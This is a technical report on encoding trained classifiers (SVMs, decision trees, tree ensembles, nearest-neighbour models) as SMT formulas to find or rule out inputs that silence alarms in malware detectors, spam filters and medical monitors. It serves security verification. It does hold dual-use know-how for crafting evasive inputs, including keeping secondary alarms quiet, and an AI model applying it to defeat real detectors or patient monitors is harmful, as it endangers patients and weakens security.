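# Using SMT solvers to find inputs that evade a classifier's alarm

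## Classifiers, alarms and the question put to a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula about numbers and other types of data true. Engineers use these solvers mainly to find bugs in software and to prove programs correct. They can also be used on a trained classifier, which is a function, fitted to examples by a computer, that assigns a label to a set of measured quantities. Once the classifier is written as formulas, a solver can look for an input on which it fails, and can sometimes prove that no such input exists. This matters most for classifiers that raise alarms, such as malware detectors, spam filters and monitors worn by patients, because someone may gain by preventing an alarm.

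### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes quantities called features and returns a label from a fixed set. A detector of malicious PDF files might use counts of certain keywords in a file as its features, and a heart monitor might use the wearer's age and pulse. For an alarm, the labels are on and off. A training program takes correctly labeled examples and picks, from a family of candidate functions, one that mislabels as few examples as possible. A low error rate on the examples is a reason to expect a low error rate on new cases that arise in the same way, which an attacker's inputs do not.

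Two families of classifier are simple enough to write on one page. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold a, the alarm is on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > a.

Training sets the classifier's weights and threshold. *Derivation of Constraints from Machine Learning Models and Applications to Security* (Falaschi, Palamidessi and Romanelli, 2020) gives the example of a heart alarm for use during exercise, which goes on when the wearer's pulse exceeds 160 minus half their age. This rule can be written as pulse + 0.5 × age > 160, which compares a weighted sum, with weights 1 and 0.5, to a threshold of 160. For a 40-year-old, the alarm goes on above a pulse of 140.

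A decision tree is a set of nested tests. Each test checks one feature, and its outcome leads either to another test or to a leaf, which carries the label. Each test has exactly one outcome for any input, so every input ends at exactly one leaf. A tree for the heart monitor might first test whether the wearer is over 60, then sound the alarm at a pulse above 125 for wearers over 60 and above 145 for everyone else. Finding the best possible tree is computationally hard, so training programs usually build a tree greedily, choosing at each step the test that gives the most information about the label.

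Both kinds of classifier make mistakes even without an attacker. A flat boundary seldom separates all the sick people from all the healthy ones, and training tolerates some on the wrong side. If two boundaries make equally many mistakes, Falaschi and colleagues would choose the one that misses fewer sick people. Missing a patient in this way is an ordinary error that more or better data may correct.

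### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input at the time of use so that an alarm that should be on stays off. The classifier itself is unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later adds the same pattern to the inputs meant to evade detection.

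Spam is a clear example of evasion. A spammer has no access to the filter's training but controls the message, and can misspell words that count against it or add words typical of legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of this kind defeat a linear spam filter and leave the message readable.

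An SMT query analyzes a finished classifier whose weights or tests are fixed, so it is a tool for studying evasion. If poisoning has left a weakness in the classifier, the query covers it like any other part of the function, but does not address how it got there.

### Formulas, theories and assignments

A first-order formula is a statement built from variables, functions such as addition, relations such as "greater than", and the connectives *and*, *or* and *not*. Full first-order logic also has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", but SMT solvers work best on formulas without them. Let P stand for a pulse and A for an age, both real numbers, and take the formula

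P + 0.5 × A > 160 AND P ≤ 140 AND A ≤ 60.

The formula is true for some values of P and A and false for others. With P = 135 and A = 55, the sum is 162.5 and all three parts hold. These values are an assignment, meaning a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. A formula with at least one assignment is satisfiable. If we lower the age limit from 60 to 40, half of A is at most 20. P is at most 140, so the sum is at most 160, but the first part requires it to be more than 160. No assignment exists, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This argument rules out infinitely many pairs of numbers, which testing them one by one could not do.

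The argument also relied on facts about addition and order that appear nowhere in the formula. In propositional logic, the three comparisons are represented only by the letters p, q and r, which can all be true together. A background theory supplies the missing facts. In this example it is linear real arithmetic, the theory of weighted sums of real variables and comparisons between them. Other theories cover integers, arrays or strings of bits. A formula is satisfiable modulo a theory when some assignment makes the formula true and obeys the theory's axioms. Without a theory, the problem is the older one of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which has its own solvers.

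Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model", and machine-learning researchers use the same word for the trained function. This report uses "assignment" for the first and "classifier" for the second.

A solver can also answer "unknown". For some theories, no procedure can decide every formula. Falaschi and colleagues note that an "unknown" answer makes the security diagnosis inconclusive, though the user at least learns that it is inconclusive.

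### The query

The whole method fits on one line:

**classifier AND this case AND attacker's limits AND alarm off**

The question put to the solver has four parts. The first is the classifier, written as formulas that relate the features to the alarm. The second is a particular patient, file or message for which the alarm should be on, since otherwise silence would be correct. The third is the set of limits on which features the attacker can change and by how much. The last is the attacker's goal, which is to keep the alarm off.

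Suppose the heart monitor's wearer is 40 and has a true pulse of 150, and malware on the sensor can shift the reported pulse by up to 15 beats in either direction. The conjunction is satisfiable. One satisfying assignment has a reported pulse of 138, which is under the threshold of 140. This assignment is the attack, and it includes the number the malware has to send. If the malware can shift the reading by only 8 beats, the reported pulse is at least 142, so the malware can't keep the alarm off and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

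The defender wants to prove that the alarm stays on under every permitted change. That claim is false exactly when some permitted change turns the alarm off, so the solver tests whether such a change exists. If the solver shows that none exists, the claim is proved.

An unsatisfiable query shows only that the system is secure within the limits the query places on the attacker, so Falaschi and colleagues go too far when they conclude from one that the system is secure. In the example, malware that can also rewrite the patient's age as 20 turns the alarm off without changing the pulse, because 150 plus half of 20 is 160 and the alarm needs more than 160. The proof about 8 beats is still valid, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can edit ages.

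The analyst needs the classifier's actual weights or tests to write the first part of the conjunction, so the natural user is the classifier's owner. In security terms this is a white-box analysis, which assumes full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that analysts usually make this assumption to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

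### Where the idea comes from

Falaschi and colleagues propose the method in this general form for decision trees, SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which label a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples). For neural networks, they refer the reader to other researchers' techniques for extracting formulas. They sketch three uses: a timing attack on a password checker, the recovery of a person's private attributes from a classifier's output, and evasion, in which malware alters the sensor readings of a "smart" healthcare system to suppress a diabetes alarm.

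Lombardi, Milano and Bartolini had already encoded decision trees for SMT solvers in work on optimisation, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's own contribution was to add separate formulas for the attacker's abilities and goal, which an analyst can replace without changing the rest.

The paper reports no solver run. It describes the rules in its healthcare example as typical of what a classifier could yield, but reports no training that produced them. It leaves experiments and an analysis of how hard the formulas are to solve to future work. The paper therefore establishes that one can state the query, but leaves open whether a solver can answer it for a classifier of useful size.

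Two earlier lines of work had addressed similar problems, and both had run their tools. In 2018 Inverso, Bemporad and Tribastone, in *SAT-based Synthesis of Spoofing Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, studied a controller instead of a classifier. The controller adjusts the cooling of a chemical reactor according to a measured temperature. They let an attacker falsify that measurement over nine control steps and used a SAT solver to check whether this could overheat the reactor to 420 kelvin. With whole-degree changes of up to 256 degrees, the solver found an attack that falsifies only three of the nine readings. It also proved that falsifying two would not be enough, a proof that took 129.5 hours.

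The three-reading attack starts by lowering the reported temperature by 181 degrees, so that a reactor at about 62 °C appears to be at about −119 °C. Any plausibility check would catch this, but the researchers had assumed that the plant had no such check. So no formula ruled the attack out, and a solver can return any solution that its constraints allow, even an implausible one.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues' *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) is closer in subject. They took an image that a neural network classifies correctly, defined a region of similar images around it and a family of permitted alterations, and used the SMT solver Z3 to search the region exhaustively for a change of label. If a misclassification exists for that region and family, the search is guaranteed to find it. To make the search finite, they divided the continuous region into discrete steps,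 and the guarantee holds only if the steps are fine enough that no change of label falls between them. They counted any change of label as a failure and did not consider a particular alarm.

### Searching by gradient

Most research on evasion uses a technique that takes less computation than a solver. Many classifiers compute a continuous score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, as the linear SVM does with its weighted sum. The gradient of the score gives the direction in which it changes fastest. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) uses this gradient to build an attack. The attack starts from a malicious input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score most, pulls the input back if it has moved further from the original than allowed, and repeats until the score stops falling.

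The attack was tested on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only increase keyword counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear SVM almost every time.

The same attack did much worse against neural networks because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that draws the search towards regions where harmless files are common, and many more of the attacks succeeded. The networks and the limits on added keywords were the same in both trials, so the low success rate in the first was not evidence that the networks were safer.

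Biggio and Roli describe a PDF detector that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013 using an SVM with a non-linear boundary. The most aggressive attack Šrndić and Laskov could devise got only 0.025% of malicious files past it, which they attributed to the complexity of the boundary. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was in effect suited to linear classifiers, and that gradient attacks later defeated non-linear detectors too, as Šrndić and Laskov themselves showed. A failed search may therefore reflect the limits of the search as much as the strength of the classifier. Much of the field's confidence in its defences rests on failed attacks like this one. Vassilev and colleagues observe that people tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, which leaves them exposed to the next attack technique.

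For a linear SVM, a gradient attack works about as well as a solver. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack adds the keyword that lowers the score most until its count reaches the cap, then moves on to the next. Under such simple limits this finds the best possible attack, so if it fails, no attack within those limits can succeed. A solver becomes worth the extra computation when the score curves or jumps, or when the limits combine several conditions with *or* and *if*. A decision tree has no gradient to follow, and Biggio and colleagues left trees to later work, but a solver can treat a tree as a list of tests joined by *and*. A solver can take much longer, though. A gradient attack needs little more than repeated evaluation of the classifier, while Inverso and colleagues waited more than five days for a solver to show that two false readings could not overheat one reactor within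 nine steps.

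## Writing a classifier as logical formulas

To put a trained classifier into a query, an analyst writes formulas that relate the features to the label. The formulas are correct if, for every possible input, the only label they allow is the one the classifier would compute. The weights and thresholds are fixed, so only the features and the label are unknown. This keeps the arithmetic simple, because a fixed weight times an unknown feature is linear, unlike a product of two unknowns.

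### Linear SVMs

The alarm of a linear SVM needs two formulas, in which the arrow means "implies":

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > a ⇒ alarm = on

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ a ⇒ alarm = off

Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give a small example with two features, each between 0 and 1, and the score −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05. Take a positive score to mean that the alarm is on. The input x₁ = 0.0526, x₂ = 0.3 scores about 0.61, so the alarm is on. Suppose an attacker can set x₂ to anything in its range but can't change x₁. The query is then

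x₁ = 0.0526 AND 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 AND −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05 ≤ 0.

Even x₂ = 0 leaves a score of about 0.008, so the query is unsatisfiable. If the attacker controls x₁ instead and x₂ is fixed at 0.3, setting x₁ to 1 lowers the score to −0.15 and the alarm does not go off. So in this case, only the feature with the smaller weight of the two lets an attacker evade the alarm. Rocha Filho and colleagues use the example to explain individual decisions, but an attack uses the same formulas.

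With more than two labels, a linear classifier computes one score per label and picks the highest. Suppose a heart monitor labels a wearer's pulse P, at age A, as high, normal or low, using these scores:

high: P + 0.5A − 160

normal: 0

low: 50 − P

A 40-year-old with a pulse of 150 gets 10, 0 and −100, so the label is "high". The formula for that label compares its score with each of the others:

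P + 0.5A − 160 > 0 AND P + 0.5A − 160 > 50 − P.

The second comparison rearranges to 2P + 0.5A > 210, which is again a weighted sum compared with a threshold. With m labels, the formula for each label has m − 1 such comparisons. To avoid the label "high", an attacker needs only one other label's score to equal or exceed the score for "high" (if ties go to the other label), so the formula for keeping the alarm silent joins its comparisons with *or*.

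### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes the same weighted sums and then turns them into probabilities. With several labels, it uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. In *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, Haque, Rahman and Uluagac study a healthcare system that classifies patients from sensor readings, and they write its logistic regression with these exponentials. Linear real arithmetic has no exponential function, and a solver given one may return "unknown".

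A formula for logistic regression doesn't need the exponentials if it only has to give the label. The probabilities all have the same positive denominator and the exponential function always increases, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability. For example, scores of 2, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The score comparisons that encode a multi-class SVM therefore encode logistic regression too.

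Many alarms turn on when the probability of "on" exceeds a chosen threshold, rather than when "on" is the most likely label. With two labels, this condition is still linear, because the probability of "on" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, which exceeds 0.9 exactly when s exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.197. The analyst computes that number once and writes it into the formula as a constant.

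With three labels, the probability of "high" exceeds 0.9 when its exponential is more than nine times the sum of the other two, and no rearrangement makes that condition linear. An analyst can still bound it with linear conditions, because the sum of two exponentials is larger than the bigger one and at most twice as large. The alarm is certainly on if the score for "high" leads the next best by more than ln 18, about 2.89, and certainly off if it leads by no more than ln 9. Proving that the lead always exceeds ln 18 therefore proves that the alarm stays on.

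### Decision trees

A decision tree becomes one implication for each path from the root to a leaf. Falaschi and colleagues join the outcomes of all the tests along the path with *and*, and let them imply the label at the leaf. For the heart monitor's tree, this gives four formulas:

A > 60 AND P > 125 ⇒ alarm = on

A > 60 AND P ≤ 125 ⇒ alarm = off

A ≤ 60 AND P > 145 ⇒ alarm = on

A ≤ 60 AND P ≤ 145 ⇒ alarm = off

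Every input satisfies the left-hand side of exactly one of the four lines, so together they determine the label for every input. For example, the alarm is on for a wearer aged 65 with a pulse of 130. Malware that can change only the pulse must lower it by five beats to turn the alarm off. If the malware can lower the reported age to 60, it can leave the pulse alone, because the limit is then 145. The solver's search covers both options because the query contains all four lines.

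Other encodings of a tree are equivalent to this one. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) writes a formula for each path and joins the formulas with *or*. Each formula combines the tests on its path with the value at the leaf, and exactly one formula is true for any input. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, writes the tree as nested if-then-else expressions, which SMT solvers accept directly.

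### Sums of trees

Many practical classifiers add up the outputs of a large number of small trees, whose leaves carry numbers instead of labels. The classifier compares the total with a threshold. Kumar's classifiers predict whether an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways, for example towards a riverbank. He has no attacker in mind, and uses the solver to look for predictions that make no physical sense. His worked example has two trees, where g is the depth of the groundwater in metres, p the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity, and d the distance in kilometres to the nearest open bank:

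h₁ = if g < 2.5 then (if p < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if p < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)

h₂ = if d < 1 then 0.2 else −0.3

The classifier predicts spreading when h₁ + h₂ > 0. It should predict no spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down, so the query for a counterexample is g > 5 AND h₁ + h₂ > 0. The condition on g leaves only the last two values of h₁. The possible totals are then 0.25, 0.1, −0.25 and −0.4, and both positive totals require a bank less than a kilometre away. The query is satisfiable, and Kumar gives g = 5.5, d = 0.5, p = 0.45 as a counterexample.

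The same scheme works with implications. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) gives each tree its own output variable, writes one implication per path and adds a formula that combines the outputs. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) encodes classifiers with several labels from XGBoost, a widely used program for training sums of trees. XGBoost builds a separate group of trees for each label. The formulas add up a score for each group and compare the scores in the same way as for a multi-class SVM.

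The size of these formulas grows only in proportion to the number of leaves. Kumar's full classifier has 100 trees of depth five, with 2,380 leaves out of a possible 3,200. Solving the formulas is harder than writing them, and it gets harder as the ensemble grows.

XGBoost adds a constant, the base score, to the sum of the trees. It stores this constant separately from the trees, so it is easy to leave out of the encoding. Leaving it out shifts every score by the same amount. If the two-tree example had a base score of −0.3, its highest total for deep groundwater would be −0.05 instead of 0.25, and the query would be unsatisfiable.

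### Rule sets and weighted rules

A rule is a set of tests joined by *and*. In a plain rule set, the alarm goes on if at least one rule matches, so the encoding has one Boolean variable per rule and joins these variables with *or*. Some rule sets are ordered lists in which only the first matching rule counts, so the condition for each rule must also require that no earlier rule matches.

Weighted rules are more flexible, because each rule that fires adds a number to a score. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, train classifiers of this kind to detect, among other things, web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One feature, W, is 1 if the page uses WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in a browser, and 0 if not. Another, N, counts the page's background threads. One of their rules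 adds −1.99 when W < 0.5 and N < 1.5, since a page with neither fast code nor several threads is unlikely to be mining. With two made-up rules to complete the example, the encoding is

r₁ ⇔ (W < 0.5 AND N < 1.5)

r₂ ⇔ W > 0.5

r₃ ⇔ N > 2.5

score = −1.99r₁ + 1.1r₂ + 0.8r₃

alarm = on ⇔ score ≥ 0

The double arrow means the two sides are both true or both false. A rule variable counts as 1 in the sum when true and 0 when false. A page with WebAssembly and three threads scores 1.9, so the alarm is on. If the attacker stops using WebAssembly and runs one thread, only r₁ fires and the alarm is off. A page without WebAssembly that runs two threads fires no rule and scores 0, which Chen and colleagues count as malicious, so the alarm is on.

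Any decision tree is a weighted rule set with one rule per leaf. But a weighted rule set can't always be turned into a tree with one leaf per rule, because several rules can fire on the same input, while each input to a tree reaches only one leaf.

Chen and colleagues check their classifiers with an integer linear programming solver, which works with sums of whole-number variables, and they turn each test into a variable that is 0 or 1. They must add a constraint that N < 1.5 implies N < 2.5, since nothing else connects the two variables. An SMT solver already has this fact from the theory of arithmetic, but the formula must declare N as an integer. If it declares N as a real number, the solver can return a page with 2.4 threads, and where two thresholds lie between the same two whole numbers, it can find an "attack" that uses a value between them, which no actual page could have.

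### Nearest neighbours

The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Falaschi and colleagues write one implication for each example v: if the input is at least as close to v as to every other example, it takes v's label. They leave the distance as a symbol for further axioms to define. The usual choice, Euclidean distance, is the square root of a sum of squared differences, so it seems to require more than linear arithmetic.

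In fact the comparison is linear. The square root can go, because two distances are in the same order as their squares. For one feature x, the comparison is then

(x − v)² ≤ (x − w)²

x² − 2vx + v² ≤ x² − 2wx + w²

2(w − v)x ≤ w² − v²

The term x² appears on both sides and cancels. With several features the same thing happens in each of them, and the comparison becomes

2(w₁ − v₁)x₁ + … + 2(wₙ − vₙ)xₙ ≤ (w₁² + … + wₙ²) − (v₁² + … + vₙ²).

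Because the training examples are known, checking which of two examples is closer to an input means comparing a weighted sum of the input's features with a fixed threshold. Suppose one example is a 40-year-old with a pulse of 120 and the label off, and another is a 50-year-old with a pulse of 160 and the label on. An input with age A and pulse P is at least as close to the first example when 20A + 80P ≤ 12,100. For a 40-year-old, the pulse must be at most 141.25.

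With 1,000 training examples and one deciding neighbour, the encoding has 1,000 implications with 999 comparisons each. That is nearly a million comparisons, which a computer can still store. The comparisons for one example define its cell, the region of inputs closest to that example. For this one-neighbour classifier, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) finds the smallest evading change by measuring the distance from the input to every cell with a different label.

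When k neighbours vote, Falaschi and colleagues write one implication for every set of k examples, with the set's majority label as the conclusion. For 1,000 examples and k = 5, there are about 8.25 trillion such sets. Each implication has 4,975 comparisons, because each of the five examples must be at least as close to the input as each of the other 995. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) gives the general counts for n examples, which are at most "n choose k" cells with k(n − k) linear constraints each. Many of these sets are too scattered to be the five nearest examples to any input. Even so, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) notes that the number of cells grows exponentially with k in the worst case, which makes searching all of them intractable.

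A shorter encoding replaces the list of sets with one Boolean variable for each of the 499,500 pairs of examples, recording which of the two is closer to the input. An example is among the five nearest if fewer than five others are closer, and the solver can count these and then count the votes. The solver still has to work out which examples can be nearest at the same time, so the formula may take too long to solve even if it is short enough to store.

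### One-way implications

An implication restricts its right-hand side only when its left-hand side is true. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) introduces SMT with the formula "not B, or R > 5", which is equivalent to "B implies R > 5", so R can be any number if B is false.

Falaschi and colleagues write their heart alarm as an implication of this kind, with nothing to cover the other case:

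P > 160 − 0.5A ⇒ alarm = on

When the condition is false, the solver can set the alarm on or off. This causes no errors in a search for inputs that leave the alarm off. The query requires the alarm to be off, and the formula allows that only when the condition is false, which is exactly when the real alarm is off.

When searching for a false alarm, the solver can report one that the device would never raise. For a 40-year-old at rest, a pulse of 70 is far below the limit of 140, so the real alarm is off. But the formula also permits "on", so the solver returns "satisfiable". Writing the rule with a double arrow removes this error. False alarms can matter as much as missed ones if the system acts on them. Haque and colleagues consider attackers who want a wrong diagnosis so that the system delivers the wrong medication.

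The opposite mistake is worse in a search for evasion. If the formula is only "alarm = on implies the condition", the alarm can be off for any patient, so every such search succeeds. Haque and colleagues' formula for trees is also one-way, with a label implying the tests on some path that ends in it. This works for their query, which requires a particular wrong label and so forces the input onto a matching path. It would fail for a query that required only that the correct label be false.

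Weighted rules need implications in both directions, even when the solver is searching only for inputs that don't trigger the alarm. Suppose the encoding of the mining detector states only that W < 0.5 AND N < 1.5 implies r₁. The solver can then set r₁ to true for the page with WebAssembly and three threads, although the rule doesn't apply to it. This lowers the score from 1.9 to −0.09, and the alarm appears to be silent. With only the reverse implications, the solver could set the variables of rules that do fire to false, which would leave their positive weights out of the score.

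One-way implications are safe for decision trees as long as the encoder includes every path, because the paths that end in "off" then cover every case where the alarm is not on.

### Inputs on the boundary

Falaschi and colleagues define the two classes of an SVM by strict inequalities. A weighted sum below the threshold *a* implies one label and a sum above it implies the other, but no formula covers a sum of exactly *a*. Rocha Filho and colleagues leave the same gap in their definition of an ordinary SVM. This hardly matters for training, since a measurement with many decimals almost never falls exactly on the boundary. But a solver considers every permitted value, and when the sum is exactly *a*, the formulas let it choose either label.

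Suppose again that a 40-year-old has a true pulse of 150 and malware can shift the reading by at most 10 beats. The lowest possible reported pulse is 140, which makes the sum exactly 160. The attack succeeds if the device raises the alarm only above 160, but no attack exists if the device also raises it at 160. A formula with the gap is satisfiable in both cases.

The encoder therefore has to find out how the program handles a tie, because programs differ. *ENIGMA* (2017), a paper on guiding a theorem prover with linear SVMs, reports that the LIBLINEAR library gives the positive label only to scores above 0. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, define an SVM that also gives it to a score of 0. In Haque and colleagues' trees, a reading equal to the threshold goes left, while in Kumar's encoding of XGBoost it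 goes right.

With several labels, the region of inputs that no formula labels can be much wider than a line. Falaschi and colleagues suggest defining each label by a conjunction of boundary conditions. If each boundary separates one label from all the rest, an input can fall on the "rest" side of every boundary and get no label. Giving each input the label with the highest score avoids this, because there is always a highest score and only ties need a rule.

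Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the opposite problem. An input halfway between two examples satisfies both implications, and if the examples have different labels, the formulas contradict each other. The solver can't return that input, so it would miss an attack that works only there. Falaschi and colleagues fix this by giving the examples an order of priority, so that a lower-priority example determines the label only if it is strictly closer to the input.

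Rocha Filho and colleagues mainly study a classifier that closes the gap by design. It rejects inputs whose scores lie between two thresholds, inclusive, and passes them to a specialist instead of labeling them. On a diabetes data set, the thresholds were about −1.16 and 0.83. The classifier rejected 60% of the test cases and labeled the rest with 92% accuracy, compared with 77% on all cases without rejection. An analyst who encodes such a classifier must decide whether a rejection counts as evading the alarm. If a doctor sees every rejected case, the attacker has to push the score below −1.16, not just below 0.

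### Scaling and other preprocessing

The numbers that reach a classifier are seldom the ones a sensor reports. Rocha Filho and colleagues, for example, scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1 before training, so their weights apply to scaled values. Suppose the heart monitor scales pulses from 40–200 and ages from 20–80 in this way. With p and a for the scaled pulse and age, the rule P + 0.5A > 160 becomes

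160p + 30a > 110.

If an analyst applies these weights to the raw readings, the encoded alarm is on for any wearer with a heartbeat. Every search for a silent alarm is then unsatisfiable, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the device is secure when malware can easily fool it. Adding the formulas 160p = P − 40 and 60a = A − 20 prevents this by rescaling the readings. Both are linear, and the limits on the attacker can stay in beats per minute.

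Scaling also changes which examples are nearest. In the earlier case with two training examples, the boundary for a 40-year-old was a pulse of 141.25. When both features are scaled from 0 to 1, the boundary moves to about 148.9, because a difference of ten years now counts for more than a difference of ten beats. A reported pulse of 145 therefore turns the alarm on in only one of the two versions.

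Other kinds of preprocessing need their own formulas. If a program caps readings at 200, an if-then-else expression can encode the cap. A logarithm isn't linear, but if a tree tests whether log x < 2, the formula can test whether x < e² instead. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is linear in weight if the attacker can't change the height, but non-linear if both can vary.

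The encoding also has to account for rounding, which is easy to miss. SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions, while XGBoost stores numbers in 32 bits, where 0.42 becomes about 0.419999987. If a threshold is 0.42, an input of 0.41999999 is below it in exact arithmetic, but in 32 bits both round to the same number, so the input takes the other branch. Kumar therefore rounds thresholds and inputs to 32 bits in his encoding, and runs every counterexample through the actual classifier to check that the scores agree.

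That check catches a faulty encoding only when the solver finds a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", there is no input to try, so the encoding needs a separate test. For another type of classifier, which adds up values from lookup tables, Kumar compared the formulas with the program's output on 20 test inputs, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². Twenty ordinary inputs would expose a missing base score or a forgotten scaling step, but they are unlikely to include one that lies exactly on a boundary. Whoever writes the encoding has to construct those inputs by setting a feature equal to a threshold, then check which label the program returns.

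## Writing the attacker's goal and limits as formulas

The query consists of formulas for the classifier, the case, the attacker's limits and the attacker's goal. The analyst writes the last three from knowledge of the system and the attack. A mistake in any of them can make the solver's answer wrong even if the classifier's formulas are correct.

### True and reported readings

When malware alters a sensor's output, each feature has two values. The true reading is what the sensor measured, and the reported reading is what the classifier receives. The query needs a separate variable for each. With P and A for the true pulse and age, and P′ and A′ for the reported ones, the heart-monitor query is

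case: P = 150 AND A = 40

limits: A′ = A AND P − 15 ≤ P′ ≤ P + 15

classifier: alarm = on ⇔ P′ + 0.5A′ > 160

goal: alarm = off.

The classifier's formula contains only reported readings, and the attacker's limits relate these to the true readings. If the analyst used one variable for both the true and the reported pulse, the case would force the alarm on while the attacker's goal required it off, so the query would be unsatisfiable however powerful the malware was.

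A spammer or malware author changes the message or file itself, so the unprimed variables describe it before the change and the primed ones describe it afterwards. The altered version must still do its harm. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, approximate this requirement for network attacks by keeping each feature within the range observed for that kind of attack. For example, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server has to keep a packet rate typical of such floods.

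### Limits on tampering

Most limits on a single feature take one line. Here x is the true reading and x′ the reported one.

| Limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | x′ = x |
| It can move by at most 15 units | x − 15 ≤ x′ ≤ x + 15 |
| It can move by at most 10% | 0.9x ≤ x′ ≤ 1.1x |
| It can only increase | x′ ≥ x |

The 10% limit is linear even if x is unknown, but it fails for negative readings. At −10 °C it requires x′ to be at least −9 and at most −11, so no reported reading satisfies it and the solver finds no attack. The two bounds must be swapped for negative readings.

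To cap the number of altered features at k, the analyst adds a Boolean variable cᵢ for each feature, counted as 1 when true:

x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ ⇒ cᵢ

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ k

It is enough to require that cᵢ be true whenever feature i changes. The solver can also set cᵢ to true for an unchanged feature, but this only wastes part of the allowance. With only the reverse implication, the solver could change every feature and leave every cᵢ false.

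A limit on total cost depends on the size of each change, whether up or down. We can represent that size with a variable dᵢ that is at least x′ᵢ − xᵢ and at least xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If each unit of change costs wᵢ, the limit is w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ ≤ B. Suppose that changing the pulse by one beat costs 1, changing the age by one year costs 3, and the budget is 9. The 40-year-old with a pulse of 150 has a sum of 170, which must fall by 10. Nine beats lower it by only 9, and lowering it through age costs 6 per point, so no attack exists. A budget of 10 is enough for an attack.

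The rule about access is easy to write backwards. A changed feature must be an accessible one:

x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ ⇒ accessibleᵢ

The reverse formula, "accessible implies changed", forces the attacker to change everything they can access and places no limit on changes to anything else. If the malware can access only the pulse, the solver could still return an age of 20 and a pulse of 149, and the alarm would stay off.

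*Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) defines an attacker as the set of components it can act through, and ranks one attacker as less capable than another if its set is a proper subset of the other's. If the access rule is written in the right direction, removing access never creates an attack, so an "unsatisfiable" result for one attacker also holds for all less capable ones. If removing access does make an unsatisfiable query satisfiable, the rule is probably backwards.

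### The attacker's goal

The simplest goal is to keep one chosen alarm off, which for the heart monitor is P′ + 0.5A′ ≤ 160. But the device may have a second alarm for a pulse below 50. Malware that reports a pulse of 0 silences the first alarm and sets off the second. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs

P′ + 0.5A′ ≤ 160 AND (P′ < 50 ⇔ P < 50).

The part in brackets requires the low-pulse alarm to behave as it would have on the true reading, P, so it needs a second copy of that alarm's formula, applied to P. An analyst can add a similar condition for a separate classifier that looks for unusual readings.

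A false alarm reverses the conditions, so the true readings leave the alarm off and the reported readings turn it on. An attacker may also want the classifier to output a particular label, such as "low" for a patient whose pulse is high. The goal is then that label's formula applied to the reported readings.

Many attack tests count any change of label as a success, which can be misleading for alarms. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that sorts network connections into one harmless class and three suspicious ones. One of their attacks, set to accept any new label, changed 94 of 1,000 predictions. Only 59 of these changes were from suspicious to harmless. Another 14 were false alarms, and 21 were from one suspicious class to another, which would not have silenced an alarm. When they aimed the same attack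 at the harmless label, it silenced 90 alarms.

The query must also require that the alarm should have been on for the true reading. An analyst who has fixed the query to one patient can check this by looking at the readings, but if the true readings are unknowns and the solver searches over all patients, the requirement needs its own formula. Otherwise the solver can return a healthy 40-year-old with a pulse of 70 and no tampering.

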